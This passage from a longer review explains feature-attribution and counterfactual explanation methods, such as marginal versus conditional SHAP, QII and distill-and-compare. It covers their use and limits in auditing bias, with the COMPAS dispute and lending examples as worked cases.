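If income and postcode are unrelated, the two versions agree. If they are correlated, the answers can differ a lot. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example, adapted here to lending. A model approves everyone in the north of a city and refuses everyone in the south, and half of the applicants live in each. The model's only input is where the applicant lives, but the analyst also has a record of each applicant's group. The applicant whose decision is being explained lives in the north and belongs to group A. The model's output for this applicant is 1 and the average output is 0.50, so the attributions must add up to the difference, 0.50.

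| | Marginal | Conditional, if 80% of group A live in the north and 80% of group B in the south | Conditional, if all of group A live in the north and all of group B in the south |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postcode | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Group | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The marginal version gives group membership no credit, because the model doesn't use it. In the conditional version, knowing that the applicant belongs to group A raises the expected output from 0.50 to 0.80 in the middle column and to 1 in the last, so group membership gets some of the credit.

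Janzing and colleagues considered the conditional version a mistake. They argued that a model's inputs cause its output, so we should measure an input's effect by setting it and leaving the others as they would normally be. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages, but because these were hard to compute, they approximated them by assuming that the features were independent, which gives the marginal version. Janzing and colleagues thought SHAP should have been defined with the marginal version in the first place.

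Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, took the opposite view, regarding the conditional values as the true ones. They warned that assuming independence could produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. The marginal version also runs the model on people who could not exist. If it fills in ages and years of employment separately, the model may have to score a 20-year-old who has held a job for 30 years. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives an example with two correlated features, where many of the points the marginal version needs lie well outside the training data. The explanation then depends partly on model outputs that training never tested.

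Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from the LendingClub website and let imaginary applicants improve their chances by changing as many as ten features to their averages, starting with those that had the largest attributions. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the applicants chose features by marginal values than by conditional ones. This was almost bound to happen with logistic regression, the kind of model they used, because a marginal value measures exactly the effect of moving a feature to its average. In another experiment, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking genes by conditional values identified more of the 40, because these values spread credit among related genes when the model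 had picked only some of them.

The choice between conditional and marginal values matters when a model may be using a proxy. Chen and colleagues suggested that conditional values could reveal a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature left out of it, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this idea to redlining. The last column of the table shows the idea's limit. If the lender's model used group membership and ignored postcodes, the conditional values would still be 0.25 each. They would show that approval is correlated with group, as a count of approvals would, but not whether the lender had used group membership itself or a proxy for it. Marginal values would distinguish the two models, but they would be zero for group membership in the model that relies on the proxy.

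Many users may not know that they have made this choice. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, some software, including SHAP, uses the marginal version by default. Users can also fill in features in other ways, such as with a fixed reference value. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that the versions gave very different results, and concluded that this made the proof of uniqueness meaningless. The proof holds once someone has chosen v, but it does not show which v to choose.

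Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions in practice. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, each with a model's score and either one of the versions or no explanation. No version made the decisions more accurate, but explanations made the reviewers more confident.

### Counterfactual explanations

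Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted explanations that people without technical training could use. They listed three purposes: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what would have to change to get a different one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have been offered one if it had been £45,000.

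To find a counterfactual, a computer reverses the usual procedure for training. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the numbers in the model, whereas this search keeps the model fixed and adjusts the applicant. If x is the real applicant, x′ an altered one and y′ the desired score, the search looks for the x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the altered applicant's score is far from the target, and the second is large when the alterations are big. The computer increases λ step by step, giving the first term more weight, until the score is close enough to the target.

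The distance d needs a way to compare dollars with years. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divided the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies between people, and added up the results. This measure tends to favour changing a few features rather than many. For the applicant who scored 390 and needed 400, with invented figures for the variation, the single changes that would suffice are:

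| Feature | Change needed | Typical variation | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | $2,500 more | $10,000 | 0.25 |
| Share of income spent on debt | 3.3 percentage points less | 8 percentage points | 0.42 |
| Time in job | 1 year more | 2 years | 0.50 |

The search would recommend the higher income. If incomes typically varied by only $4,000, the same increase would have a distance of 0.63, and the search would recommend less debt instead, even though the applicant and the model were the same.

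Other answers are possible because the applicant could combine smaller changes in many ways, such as $1,250 more income and half a year more in the job. With a neural network, searches from different starting points may also reach different answers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore recommended giving people several counterfactuals. They acknowledged that their method treats features as independent, so it may suggest a change that could not happen without affecting another feature.

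In their experiments, the counterfactuals depended on how distance was measured. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce bias against black students. With a simpler measure of distance, the search raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. With the measure above, it left that average alone and changed the exam score. It also changed the race of both black students in the example, but of none of the three white students. One of the black students, who scored 28 on the exam, would have had an average predicted grade if they had scored 33.5 and been white.

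A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the model's output for that person depends on race, but race may still matter when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Suppose a bank subtracts 20 points from the score of everyone in group B, and an applicant from that group misses the threshold by 10. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that another $2,500 of income would have been enough, without disclosing the 20-point deduction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell thought large-scale statistical analysis would probably uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

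### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

All these methods try to explain an opaque model rather than replace it. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should instead use interpretable models for decisions such as bail and medical treatment. She wrote that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. Users of a surrogate also cannot tell which of its explanations are wrong.

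A surrogate may mislead even when it closely agrees with the model it imitates. ProPublica's report examined COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objected that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate could imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS never did. Even if Rudin is right about how COMPAS works, its scores may still have had a disparate impact.

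Rudin also denied that accuracy requires opacity. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about a person. A program called CORELS, trained on records from Broward County in Florida, produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

The rule-based model's error rates on the Broward County data were similar to those of COMPAS. Its inputs are also much harder to enter wrongly. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one. Anyone who reads the model's first rule can see that it treats young men and young women differently, whereas an outsider would have to infer this from a secret model's outputs.

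Rudin used Breiman's Rashomon effect to explain why simple models might often do well. If many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple enough to understand. She proposed banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are.

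Recent evidence supports much of what Rudin said about accuracy, at least for data in tables. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six kinds of model on 40 datasets. On the 24 real-world datasets, an additive model like Caruana's pneumonia model scored 0.908 on the same ranking measure, and the best opaque model, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.909. Over all 40 datasets, two models that were more compact trailed the leaders by 0.006 to 0.014. A bank might accept that loss, but additive models can also grow too large to read, as the one with more than 4,000 terms did. Readable models are harder to build for text and images. Ribeiro and colleagues had already pointed out that a model with five to ten features is no use for text. For images, Rudin's answer was a neural network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the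 picture with parts of training pictures, such as a sparrow's head, and shows those comparisons.

Philosophers have questioned whether an explanation has to match a model perfectly. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies to Rudin that the natural sciences commonly use idealizations, which are deliberate distortions that help people understand. A physicist who ignores friction can still explain why a ball rolls downhill. This answers the objection that any mismatch makes an explanation worthless, but users of a surrogate, unlike the physicist, often don't know what it leaves out.

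Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong also applies mainly to surrogates. A counterfactual is a much smaller claim, which the lender can check by running the model on the applicant's altered details. Rudin's objection to counterfactuals was that the best advice depends on how hard each change would be for the applicant. One person might find it easier to save money and another to find a better-paid job, and the lender rarely knows which.

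It is less certain that readable models lead to fairer decisions. Rudin thought that bias would be easier to detect and debate in them. But Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell cite an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which models that mainly used features people considered fair were less accurate and slightly more racially biased. An outside auditor also usually can't choose the model. If a bank already uses a neural network, the auditor can recommend replacing it, but still has to find out how applicants have been treated.

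## Explanation methods turned to bias auditing, 2016 to 2022

COMPAS, the commercial risk score that Rudin wanted courts to replace, was already at the centre of an argument about race. In *Machine Bias*, published by ProPublica in May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues accused it of bias against black defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits their investigation with helping to propel research on algorithmic fairness. In the few years after the investigation, researchers adapted explanation methods to investigate where gaps between groups come from, and several tried their methods on COMPAS.

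### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the journalists used a public records request to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted 5 and above as higher risk, then searched court and jail records for new offences over the next two years. These are its results for black and white defendants:

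| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's case rested largely on the third and fourth rows, which show that COMPAS failed the test of equal error rates, with both kinds of error working against black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the accusation and defended the score on the grounds of predictive parity, which requires that a rating mean about the same chance of reoffending for people of any race. The last row shows that the groups are close on that test. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also disputed ProPublica's conclusion in *False Positives, False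 Negatives, and False Analyses*.

Both sides could be right about the numbers because the rates depend on one another. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of its higher-risk members who reoffend, and m the share of its reoffenders rated low risk, then

share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

Suppose Northpointe had adjusted COMPAS so that, in both groups, 60% of people rated higher risk reoffended and 40% of reoffenders were rated lower risk. With 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffending, the score would still have wrongly rated about 42% of black non-reoffenders as higher risk, compared with 26% of white ones. An imperfect score cannot equalise all three of these error measures between groups that reoffend at different rates. The difference in reoffending rates is open to question, because ProPublica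 could count only offences that led to an arrest or a charge. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the data exaggerate the difference.

ProPublica could count errors without Northpointe's formula, but it could not tell from the counts what caused the gap. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, Northpointe called its calculations proprietary and would not share them, though it disclosed that they drew on education and employment. A gap caused by prior convictions would raise different questions from one caused by answers about finding work.

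Secrecy also harmed individuals. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake, but without the formula he could not show that it had affected his score.

### Randomising one input at a time

In 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, proposed a way to trace a gap to a model's inputs. The auditor replaces one input with values drawn at random from the whole population, leaves the other inputs alone, runs the model again and measures what changed:

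influence of an input = Q(real records) − Q(records with that input randomised)

Q can be any quantity the auditor cares about, such as one person's result or the difference between two groups' approval rates. If randomising an input shrinks that difference, the model's use of that input was widening the gap.

Datta and colleagues illustrate the method, Quantitative Input Influence (QII), with a moving company whose model hires 20% of female applicants. When the auditor randomises the women's recorded gender, the model still hires 20%. When the auditor randomises their lifting ability instead, it hires more of them. The model therefore relies on lifting ability, which the company might be able to defend as a business necessity. Gender and hiring would be correlated whether the model used gender or lifting ability, so a correlation could not show which one it used.

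Datta and colleagues used American census data to train models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, first with gender as an input and then without it. For logistic regression, removing gender barely changed the correlation between gender and the model's output, which went from 0.218 to 0.215, but the influence of gender fell from 0.036 to exactly zero.

They then measured each input's influence on the gap between men and women. Randomising marital status narrowed the gap by 0.09, more than randomising sex itself, which narrowed it by 0.07. In a second model, which used a survey of young Americans to predict who had been arrested, randomising drug history widened the racial gap by 0.08. Drug history was correlated with race, but the model's use of it narrowed the gap. Removing every input correlated with race might therefore have made that model's results more unequal.

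The census model also shows a weakness of the method. Randomising the "relationship" input, which has values such as "husband" and "own child", widened the gap by 0.09, although that input carries much of the same information as marital status. Randomising only one of the two creates contradictory records, such as a husband who has never married, and the result depends partly on how the model scores them. The marginal version of SHAP has the same problem.

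Changing one input at a time can also miss influence altogether, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko had pointed out. For more than half of the 19,537 people examined in the census data, no single input had any influence on the result. Datta and colleagues therefore also randomised sets of inputs and averaged the effects with the Shapley value, a year before SHAP appeared.

### Removing a feature's trace from the other features

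QII gives race no influence on a model that doesn't receive race as an input. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) wanted to know how much such a model still depends on information about race in its other inputs.

Their method alters the other inputs until none of them reveals race, while changing the data as little as possible. Suppose the median income is $60,000 in group A and $40,000 in group B. The auditor gives the median applicant in each group an income of $50,000, halfway between the two, and does the same at every other rank, so that the tenth-richest person in every hundred also has the same income in both groups. Income then says nothing about group membership but still distinguishes richer from poorer applicants within each group. After treating every input this way, the auditor runs the unchanged model on the altered records:

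indirect influence = accuracy on the original records − accuracy on the altered records

Adler and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which one column held a number, the second held twice that number and the third held its negative. A decision tree trained on the data used only the first column. An earlier method based on randomising inputs found that only that column had influence. With the new method, removing any column cut the tree's accuracy from 100% to between 50% and 53%, because the values in each column determine those in the other two.

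Adler and colleagues also measured how many of a model's outputs stayed the same when they removed a feature, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. On the census data, removing race left a decision tree's output unchanged for 92% of people, compared with 87% for sex and 65% for education.

Those percentages don't show which group the changed outputs had favoured. They also don't distinguish between the three banks from the first section, which reach the same approval rates in different ways: one deducts points from group B, one marks down its postcodes, and one scores income and debt. Removing group membership would change decisions at all three, because it also evens out incomes and debts. QII would point to a different input at each bank, so an auditor who can run the model has reason to use both methods.

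Because the method treats inputs separately, combinations of inputs can still reveal which group a person belongs to. For example, the two groups might end up with identical ranges of income and of debt, while the highest earners have the largest debts in only one group. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the method removes all of a feature's influence.

### Imitating a secret score

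Nobody outside Northpointe could run COMPAS on altered records, so neither method could be used to audit it. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes an audit that requires only a table of past cases, with each person's score and what happened afterwards.

The auditor trains two readable models on the same table. The mimic model learns to predict the secret score, and the outcome model learns to predict the real outcome, here whether the person reoffended. Both have the additive form of Caruana's pneumonia model, with a separate curve for each feature, so the auditor can subtract one curve from the other:

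excess risk for a feature = its contribution in the mimic model − its contribution in the outcome model

A positive difference means the score assigns more risk to people with that feature than their outcomes justify. Tan and colleagues put confidence intervals around the curves to avoid mistaking noise for a difference. They also included race and sex among the features, even when the secret model might not use them, to see whether the scores still varied with race and sex.

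They first tried the method on scores whose workings they partly knew. One was a simple formula that adds 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances to predict whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. The mimic model recovered those numbers and gave zero to everything else. Chicago's police had released data on another score, for involvement in shootings, and said it used eight of the 16 features in the data, not including race or sex. In the mimic model, the other eight contributed almost nothing.

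On COMPAS, the number of prior offences had nearly the same effect in both models, but the effect of race differed. COMPAS assigned more risk to black defendants and less to white defendants than the outcomes warranted. It also overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for men.

However, the mimic model imitated COMPAS poorly. Its typical error was about 2 points on the ten-point scale, and a random forest did no better. Tan and colleagues suspected that ProPublica's data lacked something COMPAS used, and they devised a test. If a missing fact affects the score and helps predict reoffending, both models should tend to make larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores in the study. Adding 3,000 people to the data reduced the mimic model's error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage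 of cases was not the main problem.

The missing facts make the result on race hard to interpret. COMPAS asks about employment, and if black defendants in Broward County had more trouble finding work, a mimic model without those answers would attribute the effect of the answers to race. The finding would still show whom the scores disadvantage, but not which of Northpointe's questions were responsible.

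### How age affected the finding on race

ProPublica had built its own surrogate, an imitation model that Rudin criticised in 2018. Besides counting errors, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the ratings of 6,172 defendants, using race, sex, age, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. It reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk rating when the other factors were the same. The model's coefficients imply an 18% chance of that rating for a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later offence, and a 26% chance for a black man of the same age and record.

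The regression sorted people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and treated everyone within a band as the same age. Rudin and colleagues argued that this produced a misleading result on race. COMPAS depends heavily on age, and the black defendants were younger than the white defendants, with median ages of 27 and 33, which fall in the same band. If COMPAS gives a 27-year-old a higher score than a 33-year-old, the regression cannot attribute the difference to age and may attribute it to race instead.

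To estimate how COMPAS uses age, they looked for the lowest raw score at each age, the raw score being the one Northpointe later converts to a ten-point scale. They assumed that a criminal record and the survey answers can only add points, so the score of someone arrested for the first time, with no other known risk factors, should depend on age alone. From the scores of about 100 such people, they drew a curve that falls by 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33, by 0.033 until about 50 and by 0.021 after that. Northpointe's documentation described a straight line. On this curve, a 27-year-old scores about 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old with the same record.

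Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each person's score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Across four kinds of model, adding race reduced the typical error by only 2% to 3%, for example from 0.573 to 0.562 for a linear model. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

That conclusion may be too strong, because a small improvement in prediction can hide a noticeable racial gap in scores. If half the defendants were black and race were unrelated to the other inputs, a fall in prediction error from 0.573 to 0.562 would mean an average difference of about 0.22 points between black defendants and the rest, equal to the effect of being four years younger on the researchers' own curve. Much of the score also remained unexplained. The researchers had none of the 22 survey items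 on education, work and drug use, which they expected to be highly correlated with race. They criticised Tan and colleagues for trying to explain COMPAS with the same limited data, and admitted that nobody outside Northpointe could verify their own hypotheses either.

Their criticism of the regression is still convincing. ProPublica's surrogate matched the ratings well enough to look informative, but its coefficient for race depended on an arbitrary choice of age bands. An auditor who quoted only that coefficient could have accused Northpointe of something COMPAS did not do.

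Rudin and colleagues also argued that the error rates were no longer convincing evidence of bias, since ProPublica had evidently thought it fair for a score to depend on age and criminal history. They showed that a rule predicting rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under would wrongly flag black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white ones. But the gap for COMPAS was about 21 points, and ProPublica had measured it by counting errors, without assuming anything about how COMPAS handles age. A better surrogate could inform the debate over whether age justifies part of that gap, but it could not settle it, because that is a question about fairness.

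### Dividing a gap between inputs with SHAP

When an auditor can run the model, SHAP offers another way to break down a gap. Each person's score is a base value, φ₀, plus that person's attributions, where φᵢ(x) is the attribution of input i for person x:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + ... + φₙ(x)

Averaging both sides over everyone in group A gives A's mean score, and the same works for group B. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the base value:

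mean score of B − mean score of A = Σ [mean of φᵢ in B − mean of φᵢ in A]

The gap in mean scores therefore equals the sum of the gaps in mean attributions. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants between 0 and 1, the base value is 0.60 and the two groups are the same size:

| | Mean in group A | Mean in group B | B minus A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | +0.045 | −0.045 | −0.09 |
| Postcode | +0.020 | −0.020 | −0.04 |
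| Age | −0.005 | +0.005 | +0.01 |
| Total of attributions | +0.060 | −0.060 | −0.12 |
| Score | 0.66 | 0.54 | −0.12 |

Group B scores 0.12 lower on average. Income accounts for 0.09 of that gap and postcode for 0.04, while age reduces it by 0.01. This breakdown gives the auditor a place to start, but it doesn't show whether the lender is entitled to use income in this way.

The gap is in scores, but applicants care about decisions. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.66 and everyone in group B scores 0.54. At a threshold of 0.50, the lender approves everyone and the impact ratio is 1. At 0.60, it approves only group A and the ratio is 0, but the table is the same. An auditor can account for the threshold by applying SHAP to the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) instead of the score. The same derivation then divides up the gap in approval rates, but the auditor has to repeat the calculation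 for every threshold the lender might use.

SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in the software's documentation, applies the decomposition to 10,000 simulated loan applicants, with men and women equally likely to default. When the tutorial makes women's reported incomes too low, the model predicts a higher risk of default for women, and the decomposition correctly attributes the gap to reported income. But the tutorial warns that the decomposition would also attribute the gap to reported income if women really did earn less. Misreported incomes would need correcting, whereas a real difference would require a judgment about how to treat it.

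The most useful result concerns two errors that cancel out. The simulated records omit some of the women's defaults, which makes women look safer, and understate their job histories, which makes them look riskier. The average gap almost disappears, so comparing mean scores would not reveal a problem. The decomposition shows two large bars pointing in opposite directions, one for job history and one for a score for shopping at "brand X", which the model uses as a proxy for sex. Women who don't shop there get worse credit scores than they deserve.

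The tutorial then adds sex to the model's inputs. The contribution shown by the bar for brand X shifts to sex, while the bar for job history doesn't change. This suggests that the brand X bar came from the missing defaults and the job history bar from the job histories themselves. A lender could use such a model as a diagnostic, but using it to decide on loans would be disparate treatment.

These examples are about as favourable to the method as possible. The tutorial's author knew which errors the data contained, and each tree in the model tested only one input, so no input could change the effect of another. In a real lender's model, the Shapley value would also have to divide up the effects of combinations of inputs, such as a postcode that counts against only people with low incomes.

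### Auditing tools in software packages

Auditors could use existing code for these methods. Adler and colleagues put theirs online, and SHAP includes a function that takes the attributions and a list of group labels and draws the decomposition as a bar chart. Databricks, a software company, published a guide to using SHAP with Fairlearn, a package for measuring and reducing gaps between groups. The guide notes that the number of past accidents looks like a fair basis for an insurance premium but may differ between men and women.

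nobias' *Fairness Audits* documents a tool that goes beyond comparing averages. It calculates SHAP values for everyone and then trains a second model to guess each person's protected attribute from those values alone. If the attributions follow the same pattern in both groups, the scores must too, and the second model can do no better than chance. If it does better, the features it relies on show where the groups differ. In the brand X example, such a test could detect the two opposing errors even though the average scores match.

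## What an explanation cannot show about unfairness

While programmers were adding explanation methods to auditing software, other researchers were asking whether the methods could do what people expected of them. Deck and colleagues began their survey with a search in September 2022 that returned 1,003 records. They narrowed these to 122 articles, followed citations to reach the final 175, and sorted what the articles said into seven typical claims, each of which they criticised:

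| Claim about explanations | Main objection |
| --- | --- |
| They help to achieve fairness in general | Definitions of fairness conflict, and a fully transparent model can still be unfair |
| They show whether a model meets a formal measure of fairness | A low attribution to race or sex does not guarantee equal approval rates |
| They reveal the sources of unfairness | The analysis rests on unstated assumptions about what is unfair and what causes what |
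| They help people to reduce unfairness | Removing a model's use of group membership can make it less fair |
| They help people to judge whether a model is fair | Even an accurate explanation can mislead people who cannot understand it |
| They make people feel that a model is fair | This is desirable only if the model is fair |
| They let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Popular methods give people few relevant cues for doing so |

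Deck and colleagues looked for claims mainly in introductions, discussions and conclusions, where researchers tend to write more broadly. Their survey may therefore make the literature look more optimistic than the studies' results justify. The claim about formal measures matters most to an auditor, and it can be tested with simple arithmetic.

### Attribution to a group and equal approval rates

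Some of the surveyed articles treat a low attribution to a protected attribute as a guarantee of demographic parity. Suppose a bank approves everyone who earns at least $40,000 and looks at nothing else. It has 100 applicants from each group:

| Income | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $40,000 or more | 80 | 40 |
| $28,000 to $39,999 | 10 | 40 |
| Less than $28,000 | 10 | 20 |

The bank approves 80 people from group A and 40 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.50. Because its rule does not use group membership, the usual version of SHAP gives group membership an attribution of zero for all 200 applicants. A zero attribution for group membership therefore does not guarantee that the bank approves both groups at equal rates.

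Now suppose the bank closes the gap by lowering the threshold to $28,000 for group B only. It approves 80 people from each group, so parity holds exactly. Take an applicant from group B who earns $30,000 and gets the loan. The Shapley calculation needs four averages:

| What is known about the applicant | Expected share approved |
| --- | --- |
| Neither fact | 0.80 |
| Income only | 0.50 |
| Group only | 0.85 |
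| Both facts | 1.00 |

Learning the group adds 0.05 if it comes before income and 0.50 if it comes after, so the attribution to group is the average, 0.275. The attribution to income is −0.075. For someone in group A who earns $30,000 and is refused, the attribution to group is −0.35. This rule achieves parity by relying heavily on group membership, so parity does not require a low attribution to group either.

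One reply is that attributions show whether a model uses group membership and were never meant to measure parity. Whether a model uses group membership is the central question in a disparate treatment case, and so in any discrimination case under the current federal credit regulation. On this view, SHAP gives the right answer about both rules.

Deck and colleagues answer that people who treat any use of a protected attribute as unfair need to say why. Ignoring group membership makes sense if the groups differ only because of personal choices, but is harder to defend if past injustice caused the difference. Their example is standardised tests used to predict success at college. Some students can afford coaching and several attempts, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model that takes group membership as an input can adjust for this. If a developer saw a high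 attribution to group membership and removed that input, the model might start to underestimate students who took the test once without coaching.

### Inputs that carry the same information

It can also be hard to say whether a model uses a protected attribute at all. Suppose a lender's form records each applicant's sex and title, and the only titles are Mr and Ms. Half of the applicants are women, all of whom chose Ms, and all the men chose Mr. Here are four formulas the lender might use, with the attributions for a woman compared with the average applicant:

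| Points for being female | Points for "Ms" | Effect on a woman's score | Attribution to sex | Attribution to title |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −20 | 0 | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| 0 | −20 | −20 | 0 | −10 |
| −10 | −10 | −20 | −5 | −5 |
| −60 | +40 | −20 | −30 | +20 |

Every applicant gets the same score from all four formulas. Their scores would differ only for a woman with the title Mr or a man with the title Ms, and there are no such applicants. The attributions for sex range from −30 to zero, yet all are correct. A lender using the formula in the second row could truthfully report that sex contributed nothing, while scoring every woman 20 points lower than an otherwise identical man.

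An auditor can deal with part of this problem by adding up the attributions of inputs that carry the same information. The total for sex and title is −10 in every row, which correctly shows that the pair counts against women, but not which of the two the lender used. To find that out, the auditor would have to read the formula or run it on invented records, such as one that gives "Mr" as a woman's title. Real inputs also tend to overlap only partly, as income and postcode do, and then the auditor has to decide how strong a correlation justifies adding their attributions.

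### Whether an attribution predicts the effect of a change

A positive SHAP value for income does not guarantee that more income would help the applicant, nor does a value of zero guarantee that income makes no difference. People often make both inferences, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved unreliable in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

Their theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the Shapley value's efficiency property. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the real one.

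A model with one input is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone. Half of its past applicants earned well under $35,000 and half well over $45,000, and the new applicant earns $40,000. With only one input, completeness fixes the attribution as the applicant's score minus the average. Three models could give these results:

| Score for low earners | Score at $40,000 | Score for high earners | Attribution to income | Effect of another $1,000 |
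| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.06 |

The applicant's pay gets an attribution of zero in all three models, but a pay rise would help the applicant under the first, do nothing under the second and hurt under the third. The attribution depends on how the model scores people who are very different from this applicant, while the effect of a small rise does not.

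The theorem treats someone who reads an attribution as carrying out a test, for example of whether more income raises the score. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting this behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out in a model that lacks it, each measured on the model where the test does worst. For any test based only on a complete and linear attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

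Someone who ignores the model and guesses "yes" 70% of the time does equally well, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

The proof requires that some of the data used for the average lie outside the region around the applicant, and that the type of model be flexible enough to behave differently there. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues could keep a model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and change it elsewhere to give the attribution any value they chose.

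This is a worst-case result, so attribution methods might still work better on ordinary trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions could show which way to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method worked well on images.

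The theorem does not apply to several kinds of audit. All the tested methods give correct answers for linear models such as the points formula, and a gradient is reliable for very small changes. An auditor who can run the model can also change an input and observe the result. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, for a model with ten inputs and an output that cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether changes of 5% in the inputs move the output by more than 1%. The check would raise no false alarms and would detect more than 90% of the models whose output moves that much. An auditor with direct access to the model can easily do that many runs, but an outsider who has to submit every application through a website probably cannot.

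Quantitative Input Influence also avoids this problem, because it runs the model on altered records. When an auditor uses SHAP to divide a gap in scores among the inputs, the parts still add up to the gap, but the part assigned to income does not show how much the gap would shrink if the lender stopped using income.

### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

Some auditors rank inputs by their average importance and investigate if a proxy such as postcode comes near the top. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

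- faithful, meaning that it matches the importance of the inputs in the model it describes
- stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone retrains the model
- complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties

The proof starts from Breiman's Rashomon effect. If postcode and income are strongly correlated, two training runs may produce equally good models, one relying more on postcode and the other more on income. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say postcode above income. A stable ranking must then do so for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the model that relies more on income. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

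They also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of the datasets. They counted a pair of inputs as unstable if its order flipped at least 10% of the time.

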